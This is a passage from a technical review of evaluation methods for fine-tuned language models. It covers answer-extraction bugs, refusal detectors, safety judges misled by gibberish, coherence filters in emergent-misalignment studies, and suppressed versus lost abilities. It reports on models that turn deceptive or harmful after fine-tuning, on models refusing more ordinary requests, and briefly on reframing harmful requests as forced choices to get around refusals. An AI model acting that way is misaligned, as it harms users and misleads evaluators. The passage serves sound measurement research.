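| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, multiple choice | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 |
| Llama-3 70B, multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

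None of these pairs is a base model and its fine-tuned version. The two Qwen models come from one family and had the same prompts, but the program still underrated the larger one by 20.6 points more than the smaller. Nearly all of that error arose after the program had found an answer, so a score can be wrong even when few responses go unparsed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that answers often followed the format but contained more words than the program could match. In mathematics, however, the program failed to find the requested answer in more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses.

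### Numbers instead of letters, and answers inside code

Harmon and colleagues tried to prevent such problems with a strict prompt that required a last line such as "Answer: B", with no extra punctuation, lower-case letters, asterisks or trailing spaces. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which NVIDIA had fine-tuned on programming problems, still gave numbers instead of letters when the options were numerical, answering "15" instead of "B" if option B was 15. Other models that NVIDIA had trained to reason about code often put their answers inside Python code.

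The OpenCodeReasoner models consistently showed high measured forgetting. After reading individual responses, Harmon and colleagues suggested that weaker instruction-following might be the main reason, and warned that the results depended heavily on the extraction method. They saw something similar in models with extra pre-training on code. Such a model, when asked who was president of the United States, might answer and then continue with code that contained other possible answers.

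A program could recover the numerical answers by matching them to the options. Whether it should do so depends on the purpose of the test. A reader would see that the model chose 15, but software that expects a letter would fail.

### Faults that produce plausible numbers

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found another fault in the program that produced all their accuracy figures. In Greek, a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks the decimal, the reverse of English practice. The program removed commas and treated the full stop as a decimal point, so it read 17.500 (seventeen and a half thousand) as 17.5 and 3,5 (three and a half) as 35. Their fine-tuned Qwen model wrote six mathematics answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the program rejected five of them that were correct.

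Those five answers were worth only 0.45 points and changed none of the study's conclusions. But the fault penalises a model for writing numbers in the Greek way, a habit that training on Greek text can encourage. A check that used only English answers would not reveal the fault. The fault can also raise a model's score, since the program would accept 3,5 if the reference answer were 35.

GPT-OSS caused a different problem because it uses its own format to separate its reasoning from its answer. The researchers' program separated the two only if the prompt had asked for reasoning, but the base model reasoned on all 1,000 questions even with reasoning switched off. In direct-answer tests, the program therefore searched the reasoning and the answer together, and it marked 95 logic responses as unparsed.

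A related bug left a stray marker at the start of the fine-tuned GPT-OSS model's answers in a Greek grammar test. The judge failed otherwise correct answers because of the marker, and the model passed 23 of 58 items. Without the marker, it passed 40. The base model passed 32 of 57, so the bug had made a gain look like a loss.

The last of these faults changed the responses themselves. When the researchers generated new responses from the fine-tuned Qwen model, only 1.1% lacked the requested answer line, compared with 24% in the original run. The current scorer gave 24.1% on the old responses, which ruled out a change in the scorer. The new responses differed because the software switched off the model's reasoning unless a setting turned it on. Four graphics processors had run for four hours, producing direct answers in a file labelled as reasoning. The software gave no error message, and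 the researchers found the mistake because the unparsed rate was implausibly low.

### Comparing only the parsed answers

The highest rate of unparsed answers in the Greek study was 83.5%, for a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS on commonsense questions, compared with 5.2% for the base model on the same questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 70% across all the Greek questions but 5% on English ones, so it still usually followed the format in English.

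When a response lacked the requested answer line, the scorer searched the rest of the text, so the response could still earn marks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated accuracy on the parsed answers alone, those with the requested line. The table compares the Qwen base model with its fine-tuned version.

| Domain | Unparsed, base → fine-tuned | Accuracy on all answers | Gap | Accuracy on parsed answers | Gap |
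|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.3% → 18.2% | 92.9 → 83.3 | 9.6 | 96.0 → 95.8 | 0.2 |
| Common sense | 0.5% → 22.9% | 82.4 → 75.8 | 6.6 | 82.8 → 78.8 | 4.0 |
| Logic | 0.2% → 46.3% | 42.6 → 37.3 | 5.3 | 42.7 → 39.5 | 3.2 |

The gap shrinks in every domain and almost disappears in mathematics. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of each gap comes from format rather than reasoning. That may be true, but the comparison has a selection bias, because each model is now scored on a different set of questions, depending on which of its responses followed the format. If a model tends to lose the format on hard questions, dropping those responses also drops many of its errors.

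A hypothetical test with 60 easy and 40 hard questions shows how large this bias can be. The base model always writes the answer line and gets 57 easy and 20 hard questions right, for an accuracy of 77%. After fine-tuning, the model gets 57 easy and 10 hard questions right, so its real accuracy is 67%. However, it writes the answer line on all the easy questions but only 12 of the hard ones, and gets 3 of those 12 right. If only parsed answers are scored, it gets 60 out of 72, or 83%, so a 10-point loss looks like a 6-point gain.

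Comparing both models on the same 72 questions helps. If the base model gets 6 of the 12 hard ones right, it scores 63 out of 72, and the measured drop is about 4 points. That has the correct sign but is still less than half the real drop.

An evaluator who hasn't read the unparsed responses can only set limits on a model's accuracy. In the Greek mathematics test, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave a correct answer in the requested line on about 78% of all questions, and about 18% of its responses lacked the line. Its real accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The same calculation gives 93% to 96% for the base model, so the change in accuracy could be anything from an 18-point drop to a 4-point gain.

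Later in the same study, the researchers retrained GPT-OSS on the same mixture plus 2% of short examples that ended with the requested line. On commonsense questions, the unparsed rate fell from 83.5% to 25.7%, but accuracy hardly changed, from 53.7% to 53.3%, and stayed about 10 points below the base model's. Missing lines therefore seem to explain little of that gap, perhaps because the fallback search had already extracted most of the answers correctly. In mathematics, the unparsed rate fell from 34.9% to 17.2% and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so seed noise could account for changes of this size.

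For Qwen, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, writing the requested line and finishing within the token limit. The unparsed rate over all domains fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards left it at 22.1%. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, closing about half the gap to the base model's 80.6%. The rise is within the study's seed noise, and the reward for correctness may have improved the answers too. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the parsed-only gap of 0.2 points in mathematics as proof that nothing was lost.

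### Measuring format as a separate ability

Thede and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing format and accuracy separately. Their format test asks questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro and requires answers in JSON, a common data format. They measure the share of responses that a program can read and that contain every required field, whether or not the answer is correct. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, this share fell by 9.2% of its earlier level for the Llama models and by less than 5% for the Qwen and Gemma models.

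Their accuracy tests are more lenient. If a response doesn't fit the expected pattern, a language model compares it with the reference answer. This keeps most format violations from affecting the accuracy score. But the language model is used only when the pattern fails to find an answer, so it doesn't correct answers that the pattern extracts incorrectly.

Results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that the scoring method matters. On multiple-choice tests, their pattern-matching program marked 88.8% of responses correctly. They also trained a small classifier to grade answers. Using it only for responses the program couldn't parse raised marking accuracy to just 90.5%, while using it for every response gave 97.7%.

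### How often different checkers are wrong

Strict matching accepts an answer only in the requested place and form. It seldom credits a wrong answer, but it treats every format violation as an error. Lenient matching accepts a recognisable answer anywhere in the output, so it recovers many answers that strict matching rejects, but it sometimes extracts text that is not the model's answer.

For mathematics, evaluators often use a symbolic checker, which parses the model's answer and the reference answer as expressions and tests whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder data sets. They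 typically failed to match equivalents such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. Fine-tuning that improves a model's mathematics could therefore cause a checker to reject a larger share of the model's correct answers.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested how the form of an answer alone affects whether a checker accepts it. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, gave different results on half of the cases.

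With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. Adding a full stop to an accepted answer could make the checker reject it, so a model that learns to end its answers with a full stop could appear to have forgotten mathematics. As Xin notes, real responses don't contain these variants in the same proportions, so the figures are not error rates for an actual test.

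One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. For example, it would treat 17,501 grams as equal to 17,500. It also returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. An evaluator needs to count these missing verdicts separately, because treating them as wrong answers would add more false losses.

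Language models handle unusual phrasing better than rule-based checkers do, but their error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In a separate audit of 226,000 responses that rules had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

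Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that 98.6% of Qwen-3 14B's marks for MMLU answers were correct, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching and only 50.2% for Qwen-3 0.6B. These figures may somewhat overstate the accuracy of the better language models, because the reference marks also came from a language model.

In mathematics, combining rules with a language model can work well because the rules are rarely wrong when they accept an answer. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and passed every rejected answer to a language model. This raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. For this to work, the language model has to check every rejected answer, including those the rules parsed but marked wrong.

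*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) instead prompts the tested model a second time to state its final answer. This gave higher scores than handwritten extraction rules and did better in human evaluation. In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, however, the extra prompt gives the model another chance to solve the problem, and the fine-tuned model may follow it less reliably than the base model.

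### A procedure for before-and-after tests

An evaluator can find many faults before testing any model by running the reference answers through the extractor. The extractor should accept each answer with a full stop, extra spaces or the number format of the language under test, and reject answers that are off by one. Xin recommends reporting the checker's name, version and settings because a score depends on all three.

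The extractor first looks for the answer line requested in the prompt and uses a looser search only if that line is missing. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to handle a line that appears twice. Taking the last one is sensible if models tend to correct themselves, but not if they tend to answer and then start writing a new question. Recording which rule found each answer shows whether the looser search found a larger share of them after fine-tuning.

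A report needs each model's unparsed rate, strict score and lenient score on every task. Suppose the base model scores 78% under strict matching and 79% under lenient, and the fine-tuned model scores 60% and 76%. The drop is 18 points for software that depends on the format and 3 points for a reader who can find the answer anywhere in the output.

Finally, someone has to read responses to check the extraction. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 random outputs per model and found that extraction had worked in at least 98% of them. It rightly counted an empty result as a success if the model had not chosen an option. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) used 1,200 human annotations to compare pattern matching with a language-model judge, and chose the judge.

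Random samples work well for estimating an extractor's overall error rate, but they include few losses. In the earlier example of 60 losses and 40 gains among 1,000 items, a random sample of 100 items would include about 6 losses. An extractor that misreads just 2% of the fine-tuned model's responses would misread 20 of them, which could account for a third of the losses.

It is therefore better to read both models' responses to each lost item, without knowing which model wrote which. The gains need the same check, because an extractor that wrongly rejects the base model's answer can create a false gain. Suppose the reader finds that the extractor rejected a correct answer in 18 of the 60 losses and 4 of the 40 gains. That leaves 42 losses and 36 gains, and the net drop shrinks from 2 points to 0.6. McNemar's statistic falls from 4.0 to about 0.5, so a result that was just significant is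 now well within the range of chance.

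## Refusals, incoherent replies and the errors of automated judges

When an evaluator reads the replies to lost items by hand, some will contain no answer to extract, because the model refused or wrote something incoherent. Ability tests usually count both as errors. Safety tests use harmful requests and count a refusal as a success, so they need to distinguish refusals from all other replies. Evaluators mostly leave this to automated detectors and judges, which can fail on the unusual text that a damaged model writes.

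### How programs detect refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: searching for key phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained for the task, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge.

Searching replies for set phrases is a quick but crude way to detect refusals. *SLDR* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it is not". On a geometry test, this method would count "A triangle cannot have two right angles" as a refusal. If a model's output were incoherent, the method would also count endless repetition of "sorry" as a refusal and random letters as compliance.

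Lists of phrases also miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested detectors on 200 replies from 32 models, of which human annotators had labelled 94 as refusals. A list of 31 phrases caught 53 of the refusals and wrongly flagged 4 other replies, which gives a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%. The trained judge from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, did much better, catching 87 refusals and wrongly flagging 13 other replies.

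Most of the refusals the list missed used indirect language. In a before-and-after test, a change of wording can therefore look like a loss of safety. Suppose a base model refuses 50 requests, always with "I cannot", and the fine-tuned model refuses the same 50 but words 20 refusals in ways the list misses. The list would give a forget ratio of 40%, although the model still refuses all 50 requests.

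In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of replies, compared with 77.5% in the biosecurity study. A trained classifier called WildGuard reached 96.3%. A detector's accuracy depends on the models and prompts, so evaluators need to check it on replies from both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

A judge that only labels whether a reply complies can't distinguish gibberish from a refusal. The SORRY-Bench judge, for example, outputs 1 if a reply contains content that directly helps with the request and 0 if it doesn't, so gibberish should get a 0, the same as a refusal. This correctly measures compliance, but a study that reports every 0 as a refusal would make a broken model look extremely safe.

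Extra labels solve part of this problem. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) labelled replies as refuse, soft-refuse, incoherent or comply. The researchers included "incoherent" because older models often wrote very poor replies instead of refusing. They tested their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 100 replies they had labelled by hand. It found 98% of the refusals, but 16% of the replies it labelled as refusals were not refusals.

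Classifying borderline replies requires written rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague deflection with no substance as a refusal, and a request for missing information as ambiguous if the prompt was harmless but incomplete.

### Refusals on ordinary tasks

An ability test that marks refusals as wrong can make a model that has become less willing to answer look less able. Thede and colleagues measured willingness separately. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, compliance with underspecified requests fell by 17.5% of its earlier level for the Llama models and by 54.9% for the Gemma models, as the models refused more often. A model that had complied with 80% of such requests would comply with about 36% after the larger fall. The effect appeared mainly in small and medium-sized models, and the Qwen models didn't show it.

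Some of these refusals may be improvements, since declining can be better than guessing when a request leaves out information the model needs. Someone has to read the replies to determine which refusals are improvements.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Preference optimisation on the legal data reduced the Llama models' refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1%. A model that refuses more ordinary requests and fewer harmful ones could keep the same overall refusal rate, so the two kinds of request need separate counts.

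### When a safety judge reads gibberish

The single-character replies that Llama Guard marked as unsafe came from a study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues on whether harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe. They trained four small chat models on five data sets with four LoRA settings, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. In the safety test, Llama Guard judged the models' replies to 1,840 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks.

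Two of the data sets, ARC and BoolQ, had very short answers. ARC consists of science questions, and BoolQ's answers were "True" or "False". One Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe.

The table shows the results of training on ARC for each model's most accurate checkpoint, the one a developer would probably keep.

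| Model | ARC accuracy, before → after | Replies marked unsafe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 19.3% → 68.6% | 9.4% → 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

A developer who didn't read the replies would conclude that training on science questions had made the Qwen models dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard misjudges these exchanges because they are unlike its training data. When the reply is one letter, the harmful request makes up nearly all of Llama Guard's input, which may also make an "unsafe" label more likely.

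Across the Qwen-3 4B checkpoints, the share of replies marked unsafe also rose with the replies' perplexity, measured with GPT-2, an older language model. This correlation could also mean that more heavily damaged models really are less safe. The replies themselves are better evidence of judge error, because a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. A short reply to a yes-or-no prompt can still be unsafe, though, since "True" can endorse a hateful claim.

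One-word replies can also produce a low unsafe rate. The most accurate Qwen-3 4B checkpoint trained on BoolQ had 5.2% of its replies marked unsafe, compared with 27.0% for the base model. If that checkpoint was also replying with single words, its low rate is no evidence of safety. The Qwen models' unsafe rates fluctuated widely during training on both short-answer data sets.

The same fault can make a safety method look more effective than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's updates to preserve the weights' safety-related features. For Qwen-3 4B on ARC, it cut the share of replies marked unsafe from 48.7% to 5.8%, while accuracy fell by only 1 point. But SafeLoRA also made some of the short-answer models more coherent, so part of its apparent benefit may come from restoring their ability to write sentences.

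They recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. This would expose the problem, although GPT-2 has almost no context for a one-letter reply and may give it a high perplexity even when the prompt asked for a letter. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, for example as multiple-choice questions. That comes closer to how people will use the model, but it changes the test. They cite Chen and others, who found that turning harmful requests into forced choices can get around refusals. The base model therefore has to be tested on the rewritten prompts too.

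Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found similar errors in models they had altered by changing internal activity rather than by fine-tuning. A human annotator read 30 outputs that Llama Guard had marked unsafe and an automatic check had marked incoherent, and all 30 were degenerate. Filtering out such text didn't always make the judge reliable. For one small model, Llama Guard rated 47.7% of the outputs unsafe after filtering, while a second judge found that only 0.8% carried out the request. The filter checked surface features such as length and repetition, so useless text could pass if it looked normal.

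### How much safety scores vary

Even when replies are readable, a safety score can change for trivial reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two harmless instruction data sets. They repeated each run with five seeds and measured the share of SORRY-Bench requests each model fulfilled.

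In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same recipe but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 out of 440. The models sampled their replies, so some of this gap comes from generation rather than training. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

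Despite this variation, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in every case, so the finding that these data sets weakened safety is fairly secure.

The Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The Llama models' ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed might have found the opposite.

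The choice of judge can change the direction of a trend. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the SORRY-Bench judge on models trained on Alpaca, a general instruction data set with full-text answers, so incoherent replies were unlikely. The SORRY-Bench judge generally counted more replies as compliant than Llama Guard counted as harmful, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, Llama Guard's score improved between the first and fifth passes through the data, but compliance as measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose.

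The choice of prompts had a similar effect. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model looked safer than its base model on the SORRY-Bench prompts and less safe on prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. The result of a safety comparison therefore applies only to the prompts and judge used.

### What a coherence filter hides

Researchers who study emergent misalignment filter out gibberish. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In their method, a judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence.

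In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) publish their full rules for scoring replies. They normally exclude replies with a coherence score of 50 or less, then count a reply as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. To avoid missing harmful cases, they instruct the alignment judge to give a number even when unsure, unless the reply is a very clear refusal or unrelated code. Without the coherence filter, gibberish with a low alignment score would therefore count as misaligned.

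A rate calculated after filtering depends on how many replies pass the filter. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences gave 1,200 replies. Of these, 918 passed the coherence filter, and 54 of those were misaligned. The reported rate is 5.9% of the coherent replies, but the misaligned replies make up 4.5% of all 1,200. Almost a quarter of the replies failed the filter, which readers cannot tell from either percentage alone.

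The choice of denominator matters more as a model produces more incoherent replies. Suppose a model gives 1,000 coherent replies, 300 of them misaligned. After further training, 800 of its 1,000 replies are incoherent, and 60 of the other 200 are misaligned. The misalignment rate has fallen from 30% to 6% of all replies but is still 30% of the coherent ones. The drop to 6% could be mistaken for a recovery, but it comes entirely from the model producing fewer coherent replies.

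In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) induced misalignment by changing a model's internal activity. When the changes were strong enough to destroy fluency, the measured misalignment rate fell for reasons unrelated to alignment. Nadaf therefore also reports the rate among coherent replies. However, the few replies that remain coherent may not be typical. If misaligned replies are the first to become incoherent, the rate among coherent replies will understate the model's misalignment.

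Filters can also remove the change that a study of forgetting is meant to measure. In the experiments with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues exclude clear refusals and replies that consist largely of code. This makes sense for measuring misalignment in conversation. But suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 everyday questions with code, and 5 of its other 10 replies are misaligned. The reported rate would be 50%, based on 10 replies, and would not show that the model had mostly stopped answering questions.

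The coherence score can't substitute for a collapse rate either, because a fluent reply with invented facts might lose points. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 100 for replies with no hallucinations, but they also tell the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct.

The reported rate also depends on both cut-offs, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. The paper checks whether models keep the same order when the cut-offs change. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score. For the same reason, it can matter how a score exactly at the cut-off is treated. Nadaf keeps replies with a coherence score of exactly 50, while Dubiński and colleagues exclude them.

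Even with fixed scores, the way of averaging matters. Nadaf calculated three misalignment rates from the same 700 replies:

- 45.4% when averaging over prompts and leaving out replies on topics close to the narrow training data
- 50.4% when averaging over replies with the same exclusion
- 58.3% when averaging over replies without the exclusion

Misalignment increased with the strength of the intervention under all three counting rules. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size, so rates from studies that use different rules aren't comparable.

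Measuring the effect of fine-tuning also requires a base rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that one Gemma model already gave deceptive replies about 70% of the time before the fine-tuning under study. The benchmark divides any increase by the room left above the base rate, so a rise from 70% to 85% counts as half of the possible increase. The raw rise of 15 points is easier to interpret, and reporting both figures avoids making a small change look dramatic.

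### Scoring replies singly or in pairs

Judges that score replies separately can also miss damage when the replies are fluent but less informative. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small restrictions to prompts, such as a ban on commas, which made models write much shorter and less informative replies. When a judge scored each reply from Llama-3.1-8B separately, average quality fell by only 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted replies side by side, it rated the restricted ones 23.4% lower for comprehensiveness.

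The separate score combines four qualities and the paired score covers only comprehensiveness, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. But other evidence also suggests a large loss. Human evaluators who compared the replies in pairs rated comprehensiveness 27.0% lower for this model. In a smaller analysis of three models, restricted replies kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that a short reply can be accurate and well written, so a judge can't detect what is missing unless it sees the fuller version.

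The loss in this study came from the prompts rather than fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model that leaves out half of what its base model would have included presents the same problem. Showing the judge both models' replies to each prompt, in random order, would make the omission easier to detect. However, judges comparing pairs may favour longer replies, and one of two bad replies can still win, so paired scoring works best alongside a separate count of degenerate text.

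### Counting replies that give no answer

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Damjan Kalajdzievski read the replies by hand instead of detecting refusals automatically. The forget ratio for refusals was 25% for a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on recent news articles and 50% for the same model fine-tuned on general instructions.

The base model had refused only 32 of the 50 harmful requests, so the 95% intervals are wide, about 13% to 42% and 34% to 66%. A person reading the replies can see whether a lost refusal turned into harmful help or into nonsense, which a count of refusals doesn't show.

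The same question comes up in ability tests. Suppose a base model answered 200 items correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 140 of them right and 20 wrong, and the other 40 replies are refusals, unparsed answers or degenerate text. There are three reasonable ways to handle those 40.

| Treatment of the 40 replies | Calculation | Forget ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as lost | 60 / 200 | 30% | How often does a user no longer get a correct answer? |
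| Drop them | 20 / 160 | 12.5% | When the model gives a gradable answer, how often is it wrong? |
| Treat them as unknown | 20 / 200 to 60 / 200 | 10% to 30% | How much could the model have lost, with no assumption about the 40? |

The 30% is the strict forget ratio, which includes refusals of questions the model could still answer. Using 12.5% as an estimate for all 200 items assumes that the model would have got 5 of the 40 wrong, the same proportion as among the others. That assumption is too optimistic if the model tends to refuse or reply incoherently when it can't answer a question.

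The choice can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second fine-tuned model gets 150 of the same 200 items right and 45 wrong, and gives no answer to 5. Its measured forgetting is lower than the first model's if non-answers count as lost (25% against 30%), but higher if the evaluator drops them (23% against 12.5%). Treating them as unknown gives a range of 22.5% to 25%, which lies inside the first model's range of 10% to 30%, so we can't tell from the counts alone which model has lost more ability.

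Reading the non-answers can narrow the range. Suppose 10 of the first model's 40 non-answers are unparsed replies, and a reader finds that 8 are correct and 2 are wrong. The model then has 148 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 30 unknown, so the possible loss is now between 11% and 26%.

The failure rate on a safety test depends on how the judge counts incoherent replies. Suppose the base model refused 200 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refuses 140, helps with 20 and writes gibberish for 40. A judge that looks for useful help would report a failure rate of 10%, while one that also marks gibberish as unsafe would report 30%, which is the full drop in refusals. The 40 incoherent replies are harmless in themselves, but they aren't evidence that the model would refuse if it could write properly.

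The evaluator has to score refusals by the same rule for both models. Suppose the base model refused 30 items on an ability test, and the fine-tuned model answers 25 of them correctly. If refusals count as wrong, these are 25 gains. If the evaluator drops refusals, all 30 items leave the comparison. Counting the base model's refusals as wrong but dropping the fine-tuned model's would credit fine-tuning for each refusal it turned into a correct answer without penalising it for any refusals it added.

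## Lost ability or failure to show it

A fine-tuned model may still answer fewer held-out questions correctly after an evaluator has corrected the extraction errors, counted the refusals separately and compared the drop with the noise floor. Fine-tuning may have erased the knowledge the model needs, or the model may still have it but fail to use it. An erased ability has to be taught again, but a new prompt or a few training examples can often restore one that is only suppressed.

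For language models, the suppression view goes back to *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023), which found that a different prompt could restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to psychologists who, much earlier, distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what the person can access.

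Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave this effect its usual name, "spurious forgetting", in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They describe performance on a task as underlying knowledge plus "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. Forgetting is spurious if only the alignment is lost. No test measures either part alone, so evaluators must infer what is left, using methods that range from rewording the question to retraining the model.

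### Asking again in a constrained format

The mildest intervention is to ask the question again and restrict the answer's format, for example to a single letter. If the model now answers correctly, the earlier failure came at least partly from the way it wrote its reply.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew a finding of forgetting after a test like this. In their Greek study, all 12 fine-tuned models showed a deficit in common sense, which they put at 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions but requested only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points. They concluded that the models had kept the ability and that only the way they expressed it in long answers had changed.

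The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. On 300 questions, 3.0 points is 9 answers and 1.7 points is 5. The 12 results also aren't independent, because models fine-tuned from the same base model are compared with the same base score. If that base model got a few answers right by luck, all of its fine-tuned versions could score below it.

The study found larger deficits on the main commonsense test, where the four released models, using written reasoning, scored 5.4 to 9.9 points below their own base models. Missing answer lines can't explain all of this, since the fine-tuned NemotronH model left out the line on only 1.8% of these questions, fewer than its base model, and still scored 9.5 points lower. Seed noise may account for part of the gaps, but the letter-only result on 300 questions doesn't show that the rest is due to format.

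The same format failed for logic, where the base model scored 29.6% with letter-only answers, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A logic problem can take several steps of deduction, and a one-letter reply probably leaves no room for them. If the base model is already guessing, a fine-tuned model will score about the same whatever it has lost. Evaluators therefore have to confirm that the base model can do the task in the new format before using that format to look for forgetting.

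Picking the correct answer from a list is also easier than recalling it. A model that can no longer name the capital of Australia might still pick Canberra if the other three cities on the list are in Peru. Passing therefore shows that the model kept some relevant knowledge, but not that it could recall the answer unaided. If the model fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may have trouble with the new format too.

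### The gap between written answers and multiple choice

Results from a larger set of tests fit the suppression view. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool calls or US bar exam questions, then tested nine abilities the model already had. At the highest learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step), scores on tests with written replies fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and training method, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8 points.

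The gap also appears in a milder case. The table shows results on seven of the nine tests for a model trained on the bar exam with settings that balanced learning against forgetting.

| Test | Form of answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written | 73.3 | 50.4 | −22.9 |
| MATH | Written | 72.3 | 52.9 | −19.4 |
| Programming | Written | 60.1 | 45.4 | −14.7 |
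| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Options | 47.9 | 39.3 | −8.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Options | 62.0 | 60.9 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | Options | 71.8 | 71.6 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | Options | 71.0 | 71.2 | +0.2 |

The other two tests measure safety from written replies, and they fell by 11 and 12 points.

Guessing explains a little of the gap between the drops on written and multiple-choice tests. If a model forgets the answers to a tenth of the questions, its score on a written test falls by 10 points. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it falls by about 7.5, because the model will guess a quarter of the forgotten answers correctly. That effect is far too small to explain a drop of 20 points on a written test but only 3 on a multiple-choice test.

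The larger difficulty is that the two groups test different abilities. Solving a competition problem takes a long chain of correct steps, while many MMLU questions need one remembered fact, so fine-tuning could damage mathematical reasoning without affecting MMLU scores. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities with multiple-choice questions, which could help distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that is hard to elicit. Their results show that a multiple-choice suite can miss most of the damage, but until someone runs that test, they don't show that the model still has the abilities and only fails to express them.

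### Adding worked examples to the prompt

The evaluator can also put a few solved questions in the prompt before the real one. These examples show the task and what an answer looks like, without changing the model's weights. If accuracy recovers, the model had kept most of the ability the task requires.

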